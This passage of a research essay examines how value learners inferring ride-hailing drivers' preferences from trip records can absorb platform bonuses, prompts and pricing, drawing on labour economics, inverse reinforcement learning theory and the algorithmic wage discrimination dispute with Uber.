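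Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, found that cab drivers worked less after earning more, and that recent earnings had a stronger effect than money earned earlier in the shift. They suggest that a driver's earnings target adjusts with a lag. A driver who made $60 more than he expected in his first hour has had time to get used to it and now aims higher, while one who made the extra $60 in the past hour is more likely to stop working. They argue that this reconciles the two sides, since drivers can be sensitive to a target within the day without their hours showing strict targeting across days.

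High earnings could also be linked to stopping even if drivers have no earnings target. Suppose some drivers start the day tired, which trip records do not show, and these drivers go home after a poor morning but stay out after a good one. The drivers still working after a poor morning are then mostly energetic and unlikely to stop soon, while those working after a good morning include more tired drivers. Higher earnings will therefore go with more stopping in the afternoon. This selection can also make recent earnings look more important than earlier ones, though it does not always do so.

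*The Daily Grind* (Dupas, Robinson and Saavedra, 2016) provides stronger evidence for targets because it compared when drivers stopped working with how much cash they needed that day. Drivers worked more when they needed more, and their chance of quitting jumped once they had earned the amount they needed. Fatigue alone would not produce a jump at that amount. The researchers also gave out cash payments at random, which had no effect on how much drivers worked. A driver who only wanted enough money for the day's expenses should have gone home earlier after a payment, so the target seems to concern money earned by driving.

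Dupas and colleagues liken such a target to morphine, because it partly numbs the driver to the effort until she reaches it. They calculate that people with these preferences earn about 5% more than they would without them. This complicates the earlier arithmetic, in which the targeting driver lost $10. She may gain more by continuing to work on bad days than she loses by going home early on good ones. A value learner that treated her target as a mistake could advise her to drop a habit that raises her earnings.

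### What platform records add

Strict income targeting would undermine surge pricing, because drivers would reach their targets early and go home when riders needed them most. But an early analysis of 25 million ride-hailing trips, by Keith Chen and Michael Sheldon in 2016, showed that surge pay can get drivers to work longer, as Allon and colleagues report. Sheldon's own study of Uber drivers that year found positive elasticities that grew over time, which Allon and colleagues take to suggest that any income targeting among these drivers would be temporary and would weaken with experience. Farber found a similar rise in elasticity among new taxi drivers. Uber had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the agreement with independent taxi data makes it easier to believe.

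Most such studies have data only on the people who chose to work, and not on the offers that others turned down. Allon and colleagues had both, in 358 days of records from an unnamed ride-hailing company in New York, starting in October 2016. The company divided each day into six shifts and paid most of its drivers by the hour, whether or not they had passengers. In about a third of shifts, it offered a bonus that raised the base hourly rate by an average of 50%. Every evening it texted drivers the bonus rates for the next day.

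In the raw records, drivers were less likely to work when the company offered them $65 an hour than when it offered $45. A learner that inferred preferences directly from these choices would conclude that people prefer less money. More likely, the company took past inactivity into account when it set bonuses, so the best offers may have gone to the drivers least inclined to work. To correct for this, Allon and colleagues predicted each driver's offer from the offers made to drivers of a different type of vehicle who had made the same choice in the same period a week or a month before. Those offers should not directly affect whether this driver works. With this correction, higher pay made drivers of both vehicle types more likely to work.

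But pay mattered less than what drivers had already done that day. The estimates are clearest for the midday period, from nine to five, where "already" means before nine in the morning.

| Change | SUV drivers: chance of working | SUV drivers: time worked | Sedan drivers: chance of working | Sedan drivers: time worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 more per hour | +0.82% | +30 seconds | +1.28% | +45 seconds |
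| $10 more earned so far | −5.73% | −4.87 minutes | −4.70% | −4.21 minutes |
| One more hour worked so far | +57.21% | +109.53 minutes | +84.74% | +63.46 minutes |

The effects of pay on time worked are too small to distinguish from zero in this period. Allon and colleagues interpret the second row as income targeting. They also mention fatigue, since a driver who has earned more may have worked harder, but that explanation seems less convincing at this company than elsewhere. The comparison holds hours constant, and the company paid by the hour, so a driver could have earned $10 more simply because her morning rate was higher.

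The last row shows a more surprising effect, which Allon and colleagues call inertia. The longer drivers had worked, the more likely they were to continue. An extra hour also brings in money, which reduces later work, but at $45 an hour this income effect would take only about 22 minutes off an SUV driver's midday work, so most of the increase would remain. In Farber's taxi data, by contrast, drivers became more likely to stop the longer they worked. Both results can be right, because a typical taxi shift lasted around nine hours, while the average driver on this platform worked 3.27 hours a day and had little time to get tired.

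Sinchaisri (2021), in *Managing The Gig Economy Via Behavioral And Operational Lenses*, uses "inertia" to mean both a work habit and a tendency to stay with the same platform. Drivers may also keep working for more mundane reasons. A driver may have planned the night before to drive all day, which would explain both her seven o'clock start and her long midday shift. Comparing the same driver across days does not rule this out, because her plans differ from day to day. The company also paid lump sums for working continuously for a minimum number of hours. A driver halfway to one of these bonuses has a good financial reason to go on, and her persistence could look like habit to anyone who did not know about the bonus.

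The cause of a driver's behavior matters less to the company, as long as the prediction holds. In simulations, using these estimates to reallocate bonuses increased the number of drivers at work by 22% at no extra cost, or kept it the same for 30% less. The cause matters more to a value learner, because a habit, a plan and a bonus imply quite different things about what the driver wants.

Allon and colleagues could not observe drivers' targets, so they used what each driver had already earned as a stand-in. A driver who works less as her earnings rise may therefore be approaching a target she set herself or one an app showed her.

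### Feedback that corrects a belief

Some messages from a platform may help a driver act on values she already has. Stanford University's *How Uber steers its drivers toward better performance* describes a study by Susan Athey, Juan Camilo Castillo and Bharat Chandar of about 6.9 million UberX rides near downtown Chicago in early 2017. Uber could tell from drivers' phones how fast they drove, how sharply they braked and whether they were handling the phone. It already sent them weekly reports comparing them with other drivers. In a randomised experiment, the researchers gave some drivers a more detailed dashboard about individual trips. These drivers improved more than the control group, and the worst tenth improved the most.

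Athey's explanation is that a driver may not realise that she brakes hard more often than others do. If so, her earlier driving was poor evidence of how much she valued a smooth ride. A learner given only her braking data would have inferred that she didn't care, when she cared but misjudged her driving. Once the dashboard changed her belief, she drove more like she wanted to.

That reading is plausible but not certain, because Uber could remove drivers whose ratings stayed low, and some may have improved to keep their access to the app. Drivers who received warnings about low ratings, which made the threat explicit, also improved. They kept driving better after Uber told them they were no longer at risk, which suggests that fear was not the whole reason. Uber assigned the dashboard at random, so we can be confident that it caused the improvement, but the motive is harder to identify because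 a driver who wants to drive well may brake the same way as one who wants to look good in the data.

### Why a driver stops at $330

Suppose a driver often stops working after earning about $330. She may have set out to earn that much. Uber may have suggested the number, as it did when its log-off prompt urged a driver who had made $320 to keep going to $330. Or she may be worn out after 11 hours, which at $30 an hour comes to $330. As long as her hourly pay stays the same, her stopping times can't distinguish between these explanations.

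A fixed earnings target and fatigue predict different stopping times when a driver's pay changes. On a day when she makes $33 an hour, she goes home after 10 hours if she has a fixed target of $330. If fatigue limits her to 11 hours, she goes home with $363. A platform tends to pay more when the streets are busy, and busy hours may be more tiring, so the test needs a change in pay that is unrelated to demand. A company could raise pay for randomly chosen drivers in the first few hours of a shift and then return it to normal. Later in the day, these drivers would have earned more than the others for the same hours of work, but the next trip would be worth the same to both groups. If the drivers who got the bonus stopped sooner, that would favour a target over simple fatigue. The comparison would have to include drivers who went home during the bonus hours, or it would have the same selection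 problem as the taxi studies.

To tell a driver's own target from Uber's, we need to know what she had in mind before she looked at the screen. We could ask her at the start of the shift, find out how much cash she needs that day, or look at her record on days without a prompt or on a different app. Uber could test this most directly by varying the number at random. If drivers who see $340 stop at $340, and drivers who see no number stop at widely different amounts, the target came from the prompt.

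Uber may already hold some of the evidence in its records of when drivers first tap the log-off button, since that tap comes before the evening's prompt can influence them. A driver who was determined to make $330 would have had little reason to tap at $320. But a trip record that contains only the final log-off shows $330 and omits the attempt at $320. The first tap also becomes less informative over time, because after a year of such prompts a driver may have begun to aim for round numbers before the app suggests one.

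## How the designer's objective enters the learned reward

A value learner that has no information about a bonus will attribute the bonus's effect on a driver's choices to her own taste for the work. The logit model shows how large this error is and helps show when it brings the company's aims into the estimate, which doesn't always happen.

### What a missing bonus does to the estimate

Let u(a) be what option a is worth to the driver, including ordinary fares, and let m(a) be any extra payment the platform attaches to it. If she treats the platform's dollars like any others, the probability that she chooses a is:

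P(a) = exp(β[u(a) + m(a)]) / Σ exp(β[u(b) + m(b)])

A learner that leaves out m explains the same choices with a single value, û(a):

P(a) = exp(β·û(a)) / Σ exp(β·û(b))

Dividing the probability of one option by that of another cancels the sums in the denominators. The logarithm of the driver's odds is then β times the difference in u + m between the two options, and in the learner's formula it is β times the difference in û. With enough data, the learner matches the observed odds for every pair of options, so û must equal u + m, apart from a constant that doesn't affect any choice. The learner's estimate of her values therefore includes m. More data of the same kind will only reduce the uncertainty around this estimate, because the learner's formula fits the data perfectly.

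Suppose an extra hour pays $18 in fares and costs the driver $22 in time, fuel and fatigue, so staying leaves her $4 worse off than logging off. Let the noise scale, 1/β, be $4, so a $4 difference in value makes the better option about 2.7 times as likely as the other. Without a bonus, staying has a weight of exp(−4/4) ≈ 0.37 and logging off has a weight of exp(0) = 1, so she stays 27% of the time. With a $12 bonus, staying leaves her $8 better off, which raises its weight to exp(8/4) ≈ 7.39, and she stays 88% of the time.

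Suppose a learner is given data only from the evenings with a bonus. It is given the fares and the noise scale, but not the bonus. It takes the logarithm of the odds, which is 2, and multiplies by $4 to estimate that staying is worth $8 more to her than logging off. Because the only pay in its data is $18, it estimates that the hour costs her $10. It then predicts that she will still stay 88% of the time when the bonus ends, when she will actually stay 27% of the time. An assistant that planned her week from this estimate would keep booking her for an hour that costs her more than it pays.

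Adding evenings without the bonus to the data reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If the company pays the bonus every other evening, she stays about 57% of the time overall, and the learner infers a cost of about $16.80. It then predicts a 57% chance that she stays on any given evening, which is wrong both for evenings with the bonus and for evenings without it.

Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) point out in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that when a model infers rewards from travel records but omits part of a traveller's situation, the learned reward can absorb her beliefs and constraints. In their example, the records show a commuter bypassing a toll road. She may object to the price, but she may also have to drop a child at school by a deadline, lack a car, have incomplete information or be avoiding traffic that other people caused. She may even have used the toll road while her GPS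 had no signal. A sufficiently flexible reward function can represent any of these other explanations as a preference.

### From the bonus schedule to the company's aims

The company's payment schedule enters the learned reward whatever the reason behind it, but the company's objective enters only to the extent that the company tuned the schedule to it. Suppose the company pays the $12 bonus on Friday nights because it is short of drivers then. A learner that gives each hour of the week its own value will rate Friday nights $12 too high, so the hours the company most needs filled will look like hours that drivers like. If the company had picked the hours by lottery, the errors would be just as large but unrelated to the company's needs.

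Even a bonus schedule set purely for profit depends on how likely the driver is to stay at each bonus, as well as on the company's needs. Let v be what one more hour from this driver is worth to the company before it pays any bonus. The company gains v − m if she works and nothing if she doesn't, so it picks the bonus m that maximises P(m)·(v − m), where P(m) is the probability that she stays. For the driver above, the best bonus is about $7 when v is $20 and about $12 when v is $46, so the company offers a higher bonus when it needs the hour more urgently.

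But suppose the company also values a second hour at $20, and this one costs the driver only $10. She would stay 88% of the time anyway, so the company does best to offer no bonus. A learner that can't see the bonuses will estimate that the first hour is worth about $3 more to her than logging off and the second $8 more. The true figures are −$4 and $8. The company valued both hours equally but paid extra for the first because she was reluctant to work it, and the bonus hid most of that reluctance from the learner.

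Companies also have to tune their schedules to something they can measure. *Data-Driven Incentive Design* (Streyczek, 2026) uses public records of 3.8 million San Francisco taxi trips to design a tiered bonus that buys as many extra trips as possible within a fixed budget. A company might want those trips to increase its market share or make its service more reliable. But the bonus rewards completed trips, and Streyczek warns that drivers may respond by seeking shorter ones. A learner trained on their choices would infer a preference for completing trips, which the schedule rewards, even if service got worse. Similarly, if a company pays extra because it expects a concert crowd that never arrives, its mistaken forecast will enter the learned reward.

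### Prompts have no price to subtract

A learner with data on the $12 bonus can subtract it, but it has no dollar figure for the effect of a prompt such as Uber's "Make it to $330". Suppose a prompt like this raises the driver's chance of staying from 27% to 40% on an evening without a bonus. A learner without data on the prompt will infer that the hour costs her about $19.60 instead of $22. Even with that data, the learner still has to estimate how much the prompt affected her choice.

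The prompt may have acted like a payment of about $2.40 for staying. It may have made her choose less carefully, raising the noise scale from $4 to nearly $10. Or she may have taken it as a hint that the night would be busy and expected $2.40 more in fares. Under all three explanations she stays 40% of the time, but their other predictions differ. If the company adds a $12 bonus to the prompt, she stays 93% of the time under the first and third explanations and 69% under the second. Under the third, the prompt's effect should also fade as she learns that the hours after a prompt pay no better than others.

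To estimate the prompt's effect in dollars, the learner therefore needs data from evenings without the prompt and an assumption about how the prompt works. Uber highlighted the "Keep driving" button, so a learner that mistakes the prompt's effect for the driver's taste will overestimate how much she likes to keep driving.

### Values and the way a person decides

The three explanations of the prompt differ in how the driver gets from what she wants to what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this step the planner, and prove that one cannot separate it from a person's values using behaviour alone. In their notation, a planner p takes a reward function R and produces a policy π, the person's rule for acting. Even a learner that knows the driver's entire policy has to split it into a planner and a reward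 function for which p(R) = π.

Any reward function is consistent with the observed policy π under some planner, because a planner can output π whatever the reward function is. For example, a driver who logs off at seven might love evening work but have a planner that makes her log off at seven whatever she prefers.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out this absurd one, and most of the paper explains why. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both the planner and the reward function. By this measure, several absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. The driver may want nothing and act from pure habit, want to do exactly what she does in every situation, or want the opposite and always pick the worst option. Specifying any of these takes little more than a description of her behaviour. A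 sensible explanation also has to specify which biases she has and how strong they are, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without claiming a proof, that this makes it longer.

Another of their results doesn't depend on that argument. Reversing the sign of every reward in an explanation that fits, and making the planner seek whatever it used to avoid, gives a new explanation that fits equally well and is about as long. Simplicity therefore can't be used to tell whether the driver likes or hates rest. If a system maximises one of the fitting reward functions, her behaviour can't rule out a loss at least half as bad as the worst possible.

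The logit model avoids this problem by assuming that the driver tends to choose the better option (β is positive) and errs only at random. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they include a judgement about what counts as deciding well, which can't be learned from observation alone. They think people share such assumptions, which would explain why we often agree about what someone else wants. A value learner needs them too, but they can be poorly chosen. For example, random error is a poor description of a driver whose app always pushes her in the same direction.

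Armstrong and Mindermann also consider manipulative advertising, where a system shows people ads and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. They model a person who behaves rationally when left alone and follows a different policy when manipulated. She may want different things when manipulated, or the manipulation may override wants that stay the same. Both explanations fit everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that an action overrides a person's reward function when it leads her to behave in ways that score badly on that function.

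This standard distinguishes the bonus from the prompt, because a driver who stays for the $12 bonus ends up $8 better off, while one who stays because of the prompt ends up $4 worse off. But we can apply the standard only if we already know the driver's reward function, which the learner was trying to find.

### Trips the driver was never offered

The logit formula also needs a list of the options, and the learner may have the wrong list. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one she noticed. A robot that assumes she compared it with a cheaper, fuller pack will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

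Trip records can easily lead to the same mistake. Suppose Uber sends a driver two requests, the first with a pickup 18 minutes away and the second with one 14 minutes away. She declines the first, whose rider then gives up, and accepts the second. Nearby drivers complete trips with pickups of 5 and 9 minutes. A learner that has only completed trips may treat all three pickups as her options and infer that she likes long ones, because she took the longest. In fact, she took the shorter of the two that Uber offered her.

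Freedman and colleagues distinguish five kinds of mismatch between the person's real list of options and the list the learner assumes. In the most dangerous kind, the best option appears only on the learner's list, and the person's list includes an option that the learner's lacks. They simulated each kind 24 times on small grid maps with patches of lava that the person wanted to avoid. They measured regret, which is how much worse the robot did than it would have done with the right list. Mean regret was 2.06 for the most dangerous kind, 0.23 when the learner's list contained everything on the person's list plus a better option, and close to zero for the other three kinds.

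The median was zero for every kind, so most wrong lists did little damage, but a few did a lot. In the worst run, regret reached 24.7. The learner makes its worst errors when the person's choice is the worst item on the learner's list, because it then infers the opposite of what she wants. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a longer list. In the pickup example, adding the declined request would stop the learner from thinking that she always prefers the longest pickup, but she would still seem to prefer 14 minutes to 5.

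They also prove that a wrong list does no harm on average if two conditions hold. The person must be as likely to get one list while the learner gets the other as the reverse, and the person must choose the same thing from both. Neither condition is plausible on a platform, where the company decides which requests a driver sees.

Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes part of how the company decides which trips to offer drivers. Uber estimates the value of having a driver in each place at each time, based on how busy drivers are and how many trips they complete. Its matching system then favours trips that take drivers to high-value places. Uber estimates this value for its own system, and it doesn't measure what drivers want. The two do overlap, since Uber reports that the change raised driver earnings by 0.52% and cut rider cancellations by 2.2%. But if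 a learner assumes that drivers picked their trips from every open request in the city, it will infer that they like going wherever Uber's estimate is high. Uber's objective would then enter the learned reward, with no bonus that the learner could subtract to remove it.

### Payments that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Some payments have no effect on behaviour at all. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions to a reward function never change the best policy. These are payments for moving from a state s to the next state s′ that take the form:

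F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the potential Φ gives each state a number, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Engineers use extra rewards to guide a system while it trains, a technique called reward shaping. Extra rewards that don't have this form can teach the system the wrong behaviour.

Suppose there is no discount (γ = 1). The company pays a driver $5 whenever she enters the airport zone and takes $5 back whenever she leaves. Each visit nets her nothing, so the payments give her no reason to change her plans as long as she ends her day elsewhere. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that the payments around any route that returns to its starting point must add up to zero, so no one can profit by repeating the route.

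A quest bonus doesn't meet this condition, and Uber would have little reason to offer one that did. With Uber's offer of $270 for 70 trips, the bonus for the 70th trip does equal a difference in potential if every state with fewer than 70 trips has a potential of 0 and every other state has a potential of 270. The deadline isn't a problem either, because Devlin and Kudenko extended the result in 2012 to potentials that change over time, as the course notes *Reward Shaping* explain. But the driver's count returns to zero when the next Quest begins, and if the bonus were based on a potential, she would then have to return the $270. Uber lets her keep it, so going from zero trips to 70 and back to zero leaves her $270 richer.

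A payment that leaves behaviour unchanged is also invisible to anyone who sees only the behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the resulting limit: from behaviour alone, a learner can identify a reward function only up to a potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version of this for a broad class of problems in which the effects of each action stay fixed. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a formula for every reward function that fits an observed policy. With β set to 1 and the time indices left out, the formula is:

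r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)]

The first term comes from the observed choices. The function ν can assign any number to each state, and E is the average over the states that might come next. Each choice of ν gives another reward function that produces the same behaviour. To choose among them, the paper adds assumptions such as sparsity, meaning that most rewards are zero. On a platform, assuming sparsity could favour the designer's payments over the driver's values, because a Quest pays out on a single trip.

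Econometricians often fix the reward of one action in advance instead, as Wu and colleagues did at DiDi when they set the reward for logging off to zero. Another approach is to observe the same person in several tasks. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) provides a framework for working out how much ambiguity this removes. More tasks would not necessarily solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since a strange planner can fit behaviour in all of them.

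Neither approach removes a bonus from the estimate. Fixing the value of logging off at zero still leaves the $12 bonus in the estimated value of staying, and a bonus that the company pays in every task distorts the estimate in every task. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) states that when the assumed model of behaviour is wrong, the recovered reward is still well defined but may not be the person's own.

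*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a situation closer to a platform's, in which a leader acts and a follower responds. The goal is to learn any reward that leads to roughly the same best responses as the follower's actual reward. Even this can be impossible when the learner observes only one fixed pair of strategies. If the company in the earlier example pays $12 every night, an observer learns only that the driver stays 88% of the time at that price. She may hate the hour and care a great deal about money, or she may care little about either. Without knowing which is true, the observer can't predict what she would do for $6.

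### Would a competent learner leave out pay?

Economists generally include pay when they estimate preferences from choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists estimate preferences largely to predict the effects of untried policies. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning more often want to train a machine from demonstrations. A machine may copy behaviour well under the current incentives without separating u from m, but predicting what happens when the incentives change requires separating them.

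Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars more heavily than almost any other country. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated Danes' preferences under the existing tax and then calculated what would happen under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. If they had left the tax out, they might have mistaken its effect for a dislike of new cars.

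The objection therefore holds for the simplest version of the problem. The learned reward equals u + m only if the learner omits m, and some researchers have the data to include it. The DiDi researchers, for example, had the company's finance records. But a platform may offer each driver a different bonus that outsiders never see, whereas Denmark's tax rates are public. Streyczek's taxi data include fares but not what drivers took home, so Streyczek has to assume that pay rises in proportion to fares, which would be badly wrong under a Quest.

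Accurate pay data can also mislead if the company pays more to reluctant drivers, as it may have done in the records Allon and colleagues studied. Suppose the driver for whom the hour costs $22 gets the $12 bonus and stays 88% of the time, while a second driver, for whom it costs $8, gets no bonus and stays 92% of the time. A learner that assigns both drivers the same cost will estimate that drivers dislike money.

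Tran and colleagues point out that choices reveal how travellers trade time against money only if prices are unrelated to the unrecorded reasons for those choices. Streyczek tries to meet this condition by predicting each driver's revenue per trip from other drivers' revenue, as the New York taxi studies did with hourly pay. This helps, but Streyczek acknowledges that the method could still fail if drivers notice a surge in demand themselves and change their plans.

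An analysis would still need a source other than pay data for the prompts and the requests that went to other drivers. Uber could presumably reconstruct both from its own logs, but a researcher with public trip data could not.

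## When pay is set from a driver's own record of acceptances

Uber logs the trips a driver turns down as well as those she takes. Since the company began showing pay upfront, each response has also been a yes or no to a stated price. A company with such a log could estimate the lowest pay each driver will accept and offer her that. Uber denies doing this, but many of its drivers believe it does. If a platform did this, its earlier estimates would influence the choices it used to make later ones.

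### From one offer to the next

Economists call the lowest pay at which someone will take a job her reservation wage. Suppose a company thinks a driver's reservation wage for a certain kind of trip is equally likely to be $10 or $14. The trip brings in $20 before the company pays her. If there will be only one such trip, the company does best to offer $14. She will accept in either case, and the company will keep $6. If it offered $10, it would keep $10 if she accepted, but there is only a 50% chance that she would, so it would make $5 on average.

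If there will be a second trip, the company gains by experimenting with a $10 offer on the first. If she accepts, the company learns that $10 is enough, offers $10 again and makes $20 in total. If she refuses, it offers $14 for the second trip and makes $6. The average is $13, compared with $12 from offering $14 twice. A driver who would work for $10 earns $20 over the two trips, instead of the $28 she would have earned from a company that learned nothing about her.

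Real drivers are less consistent, so one response is weak evidence of a driver's reservation wage. In the logit model with a noise scale of $2, a driver whose reservation wage is $10 accepts a $12 offer 73% of the time, and one whose reservation wage is $14 accepts it 27% of the time. Each acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that her reservation wage is $10 rather than $14 by about 2.7, and five in a row make the company more than 99% sure. This can happen without anyone at the company planning an experiment. A model trained to predict who accepts which offers would learn the same pattern, and a pricing system that used its predictions to cut costs would then offer less to drivers who are likely to accept less.

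### What an acceptance reveals

An acceptance shows that the driver preferred the offer to her alternatives as she saw them at that moment. One alternative is to wait for the next request, so her reservation wage depends partly on what the company has been offering.

Suppose a trip costs a driver $8 in time, fuel and fatigue. If she refuses it, she can expect another like it, but waiting uses up a fifth of what she would gain. When the company usually offers $18, the next trip would gain her $10, so waiting is worth $8 to her and she accepts any offer of at least $16. The company learns this and starts offering $16. Once she expects $16, waiting is worth only $6.40, and she accepts $14.40. Another round brings this down to $13.12. The company's estimate of the lowest pay she would accept was right each time, and her costs and tastes haven't changed, but she now works for almost $5 less than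 the original $18.

A second app could stop the fall. If a rival usually offers $12 for a trip that costs her $8, waiting for the rival is worth 80% of the $4 difference, or $3.20, so she refuses anything below $11.20. A learner that took $11.20 as her cost would overestimate it by $3.20, because part of that figure comes from the rival's pay.

None of these amounts is what she thinks the trip should pay. A British driver made this point in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford study of Uber's pay. He had complained to Uber about the gap between what a passenger paid and what he received. By his account, Uber replied that "you saw the upfront price, you took it, that means you accept it". That may fairly describe what he agreed to, but he complained because it wasn't what he wanted.

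Drivers may also accept a trip because they believe that declining it would hurt their later offers, even if that belief is wrong. Another driver told Binns and colleagues that when requests stop coming after he has rejected two, he wonders whether the system is ignoring him and feels he had better accept the next one "whether it suits me or not". *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System*, from the San Francisco Public Press, reports that drivers in San Francisco have also claimed that the app slows down offers to those who decline low fares, which Uber disputes.

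### The charge of algorithmic wage discrimination

The best-known argument that platforms exploit this information comes from Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, Dubal (2023) uses "algorithmic wage discrimination" to mean paying individual workers different hourly wages for broadly similar work, through changing formulas that draw on detailed data about location, behaviour, demand and supply. She compares it to price discrimination, in which a shop charges each customer as much as it thinks they will pay. A platform can instead set each worker's pay to get the behaviour it wants, perhaps for the least it calculates the worker will accept.

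Dubal spent several years studying ride-hailing drivers in California who were organising for better conditions. Those who depended most on the work often compared it to gambling, because they could not predict how much they would earn in an hour. She doubts that disclosure would help much, because the systems keep changing and the companies have far more power than the drivers. She instead proposes banning this way of setting pay, even for workers who agree to it.

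According to Michigan Public (2023), Uber replied that it does not personalise fares or use a driver's acceptance rate, total earnings or trip history to calculate them. Lyft called the paper biased and said it relied on cherry-picked data. In a footnote about an earlier denial by Uber, Dubal notes that outsiders have no way to judge whether the denial is accurate. Outsiders also have trouble confirming the accusation for the same reason.

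Part of the disagreement comes from how broad Dubal's definition is. It covers two drivers who earn different amounts because one is closer to a busy district or because the platform sends them different work. Evidence of unequal pay for similar work can therefore support her case without showing that a company learns from acceptances. Only learning from acceptances would create the loop in which a driver's past choices set the pay in their next offer.

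A popular demonstration has the same weakness. WFDD (2023), a North Carolina radio station, reported on two brothers who both drove for Uber and sat in the same room comparing the offers on their apps. Uber offered one brother slightly more for a nearly identical job, and they could only guess why. The gap could have come from their past behaviour, a small difference between the jobs, or a price that Uber had varied at random to see how drivers would respond.

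### What British drivers' records show

Binns and colleagues had much better data. Under European and British data protection law, people can request a copy of the personal data that a company holds on them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, made such requests on behalf of 258 British drivers. Uber typically returned 40 to 45 files per driver, and together the files covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers used these files to compare drivers' work before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which began in London in February 2023. Dynamic pricing let Uber set the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, instead of taking a fixed share of the fare.

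Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, fell from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. These figures count all the time drivers spent logged in and ready to work, before deducting their costs for fuel, insurance and maintenance. Binns and colleagues found a much smaller fall, from £37.01 to £35.91, when they counted only the time Uber treats as work, from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. Most of the loss therefore came from drivers spending a larger share of their time waiting. In most months since 2023, they spent more time waiting for their next job than carrying passengers.

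Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips it took more than half. Its mean share stayed at 25%, as Uber had claimed, because on other trips it took very little or paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. But Uber tended to take larger shares of higher fares. The amount it kept after paying drivers rose by 38% for each hour they spent on trips, from £8.47 in the period up to February 2022 to £11.70 after the change. Uber still had to pay its staff and other costs out of that amount.

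Of 114 drivers with records for both the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour after it and 21 earned more.

Binns and colleagues also tested whether old trips still helped to predict pay. They trained linear models on one year's trips, using more than 60 variables such as distance, duration and time of day, and tested them on trips from another year. They scored the models by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model no better than guessing the average, and negative for a worse one. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, but one trained on trips from 2022 scored −54 on trips from 2023. They conclude that what drivers have learned from past trips about pay may no longer help them.

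Their other results make that conclusion less secure. A model trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on trips from 2024, so an experienced driver's sense of what a trip pays may have held up better than the collapse suggests. Some of the collapse may come from the 2022 data, because Uber changed what it recorded in some files that February. Models trained and tested on 2024 trips scored 0.89, so pay still followed trip details closely, but this doesn't rule out personal pricing. Uber could pay one driver 5% less than everyone else on every trip and the score would barely change, because most of the variation in pay comes from how long trips are.

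These records do not show that Uber sets pay from individual histories. A new formula that treated every driver alike could also have lowered pay and raised Uber's share. Drivers told the researchers that many new drivers had joined, which would lengthen waits under any formula. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability. The study used 258 volunteers from about 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and drivers with complaints may have been more likely to sign up. Uber has called the study's data incomplete and selective, according to GeekWeek's *Polscy kierowcy nie wytrzymali. Tajny algorytm obniżał im pensje*, a Polish news report.

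They also found that drivers whose hourly pay held up tended to accept a somewhat larger share of requests than those whose pay fell. This seems to count against the suspicion that Uber was offering less to its most willing drivers. But a driver who refuses fewer requests presumably also waits less, which raises her hourly pay even if each trip pays badly.

In the United States, the per-trip pattern is the opposite. Kala (2026), in *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, a preliminary study, compares markets as Uber moved them to algorithmic pay in 2022 and finds that the change lowered drivers' average earnings per trip and made pay more personalised. Earnings per trip fell further for drivers who rejected fewer offers, which Kala considers consistent with Uber learning the lowest pay they would accept. The change also shortened drivers' waits between trips and lowered passengers' fares, so a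 ban like the one Dubal proposes could lengthen waits and raise fares.

A simpler explanation for the difference between drivers is that the same change let them see a trip's pay before accepting it. Choosy drivers could then turn down the worst-paid trips and leave them to everyone else. Earnings per trip would diverge even if Uber offered every driver the same pay for the same trip. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to know the pay offered for each trip a driver refused.

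### The claim in Amsterdam

In early September 2026, Worker Info Exchange International took the dispute to the Amsterdam District Court. It filed a collective action against Uber for drivers in the UK, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Germany, Poland and Romania, according to Richardson (2026), in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*. The Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* reports that the claim relates to about 241,000 drivers and seeks damages and an order to stop the practices.

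According to 24 Chasa's Bulgarian newspaper report *241 000 шофьори на Uber съдят компанията*, the claimants allege that Uber tracks which trips each driver accepts or refuses, and when and where he works, to predict the lowest pay he would take. Two drivers could then receive different offers for the same trip. They accuse Uber of subjecting drivers to solely automated decisions, including profiling, in breach of the EU's data protection regulation. They also say it unlawfully trained its algorithm on drivers' past data, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm* (2026).

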